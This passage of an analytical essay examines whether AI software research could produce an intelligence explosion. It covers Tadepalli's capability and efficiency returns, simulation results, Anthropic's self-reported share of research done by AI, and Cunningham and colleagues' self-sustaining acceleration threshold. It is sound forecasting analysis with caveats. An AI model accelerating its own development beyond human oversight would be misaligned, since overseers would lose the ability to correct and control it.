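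In most models of a software explosion, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He therefore splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy. He holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

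If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly and research waits for people to do the rest. With α for the share of tasks that AI can do, L for the number of human researchers and σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the most research that unlimited AI labour allows is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. The ceiling is then about six times what people could do alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90 per cent.

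If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks. Total research cannot exceed the human labour plus the AI labour that the chips supply, so a higher ceiling does not help without more AI labour to reach it. An explosion therefore requires both parts to improve fast enough, because the slower one determines the long-run outcome.

Each part has its own version of r. When cumulative research doubles, the efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles, and the capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. Tadepalli shows that growth keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, and that in his model technology then becomes infinite in a finite time.

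For efficiency, he takes a weighted average of four of the rates in the table. The cost of running open models gets half the weight, and image recognition and the two estimates for training language models between 2012 and 2023 get a sixth each. On this average, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Staff grew about 2.4-fold, so the efficiency returns are 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

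The result depends heavily on the weights, so reporting it to two decimal places overstates its precision. The efficiency returns would be 1.36 using only the cost of running models and 0.78 using only the three training estimates. Tadepalli prefers the running cost because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run, but that estimate relies on a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025.

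Tadepalli measures AI capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. On his estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work people still do.

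This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The margin above 1 depends on extrapolation, because only 15 of the tasks took people longer than four hours and the longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last for months. Using the lowest plausible value for either the division of work or σ would still leave the returns above 1, but using both lowest values would lower them to about 0.5.

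Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each uncertain figure from a range. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

His firmer result is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since it gave the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

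Tadepalli's simulations leave out one of the main objections to a software explosion, that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold AI researchers back. In his model, computing power is used only to run those researchers. Whitfill and Wu's estimates give conflicting evidence on whether the shortage is real, and if it is, an explosion is less likely than the model implies. Tadepalli also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, and he treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only more efficient.

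### Does the 2013 claim hold for software?

If either of Tadepalli's returns is below 1, and staff and chips stay fixed, the technology's growth rate falls towards zero, so it improves subexponentially. Yudkowsky drew a very similar link in 2013 between averting an explosion and subexponential growth. But he applied it to the past, and the inputs to AI research were never fixed.

The growth of those inputs matters far more here than it did for chips. Chip density outgrew chip research by so much that errors in counting the research could hardly bring r down to 1. At the rates Tadepalli uses, AI companies' staff grew about 13-fold in three years while efficiency grew about 16-fold. If efficiency had only doubled each year, it would have grown eightfold and r would have been 0.8. That growth would also have looked exponential, and existing measurements are too rough to rule it out.

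A regular curve with an r below 1 is therefore compatible with the history of AI software. The retrodiction argument rules out that curve for chips if we assume that chipmakers' research drove progress, but not for software. The software record isn't evidence for the curve either, since an r of 1.3 fits about as well.

Even a small contribution from AI to the research would change the conclusion. Tadepalli assumes that AI did little of the research in the years behind his estimates. If AI tools had raised each employee's output by 6 per cent a year, research input would have grown as fast as efficiency, and the efficiency returns would be exactly 1. For chips, faster computers would have had to raise engineers' productivity by about 28 per cent a year to have the same effect.

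### AI takes part in its own research

By 2026 the assumption that people do nearly all the research had become doubtful. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI is already speeding up the company's development of AI, though it can't yet design and develop its own successor unaided. Chan and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's measurements. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

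These figures are self-reported. For the second, Anthropic's staff sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each kind by the time people spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published totals but not the task list or the ratings, so outsiders can't check the totals. OpenAI and Google also report that their staff use AI for most technical work. But OpenAI's tests include research debugging problems that experienced people can solve and its GPT-6 model can't.

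The share of work done by AI also differs from its effect on the pace of research. Suppose the 26 per cent were the automated share in Tadepalli's model. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output could then rise only about 2.2-fold, because people would still have to do the other 74 per cent. A company could also automate a large share of its coding without speeding up its research, if coding had never been the bottleneck.

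Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the effect on pace directly. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if people and computing power stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on three quantities multiplied together:

- the returns to research, which correspond to r
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable
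- the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement produces a proportionally larger one. The more a gain in model capability adds to research, the lower r can be for this to happen.

The economists quantify the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculate that the threshold is a 15 per cent rise in research productivity for each extra point. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent a point since companies introduced coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. Over ten points, productivity would rise 2.4-fold at 9 per cent a point and about fourfold at the threshold.

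On this estimate, the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, but Cunningham and colleagues find that it has been getting stronger. The evidence behind the estimate is weak. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They write that the least certain link is how much an increase in models' capability speeds up the discovery of algorithms. The 9 per cent is meant to measure that link.

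A loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose running a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress on that step could be very fast, but even eliminating all of its computing would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect the biggest gains where a computer can check the result using few resources, as when AI rewrites code to run faster, and smaller gains where testing an idea takes many.

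Even if software research alone is below the threshold and would fizzle out, it could be part of a larger loop that accelerates. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Unlike a software explosion, this larger loop requires building factories, which takes time.

### Time and effort come apart

For decades, research effort rose steadily over time, so researchers could not tell from the record whether effort or the passage of time drove progress. AI labour can break that link because a company can expand it without hiring anyone, and can do so suddenly when a better model arrives. If the Anthropic figures are roughly right, research per employee has started to change much faster than it did when companies could add research effort only by hiring.

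Software should also respond to such changes much sooner than chips did. In the basic model, progress depends on cumulative research. For chips, that total equalled about 14 years of work at the pace of the time. For AI software, it equals only about 14 months, given the rate at which AI companies have been hiring.

With r at 1.07, if AI companies froze their staff and got no extra help from AI, efficiency would grow about 2.9-fold over the next two years, compared with 6.3-fold on the old trend. A similar freeze in chip research would have had little visible effect in that time. If AI instead raised each employee's output by 50 per cent a year while hiring continued, annual efficiency growth should climb from 2.5-fold to about 3.9-fold, and most of that increase should come within two years.

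The models now make different predictions about measurements that companies could take in the next few years.

| Model | What should happen as AI does more of the research |
|---|---|
| Progress follows the calendar | Efficiency keeps growing at its old rate |
| Thinking drives progress, r above 1 | Growth speeds up and keeps speeding up even if staff and computing power stop growing |
| Thinking drives progress, r below 1 | Growth may speed up at first, but slows if staff and computing power stop growing |
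| Experiments are the bottleneck | Growth follows the supply of computing power and hardly responds to extra AI labour |
| AI can improve only some parts of the software | Growth speeds up for a while and stalls when the other parts hold it back |

Faster progress alone would count against the calendar model but would not show that r is above 1. The total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and staff numbers have been rising too, so progress could speed up even if the software loop were too weak to sustain itself. Researchers would have to subtract the contribution of those inputs, and the result would depend on how they measured that contribution.

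If efficiency kept growing at its old rate despite a great deal of extra AI labour, that would seriously undermine Yudkowsky's premise that the pace of improvement depends on how much thinking the researchers do. It could also mean that experiments had become the bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill suggest an experiment that could separate these explanations by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. If progress depends on experiments, the groups with more computing should find more improvements, even if every group has as much AI labour as it can use.

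The calculations also require figures that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI models for research, the closest thing to a headcount of AI researchers.
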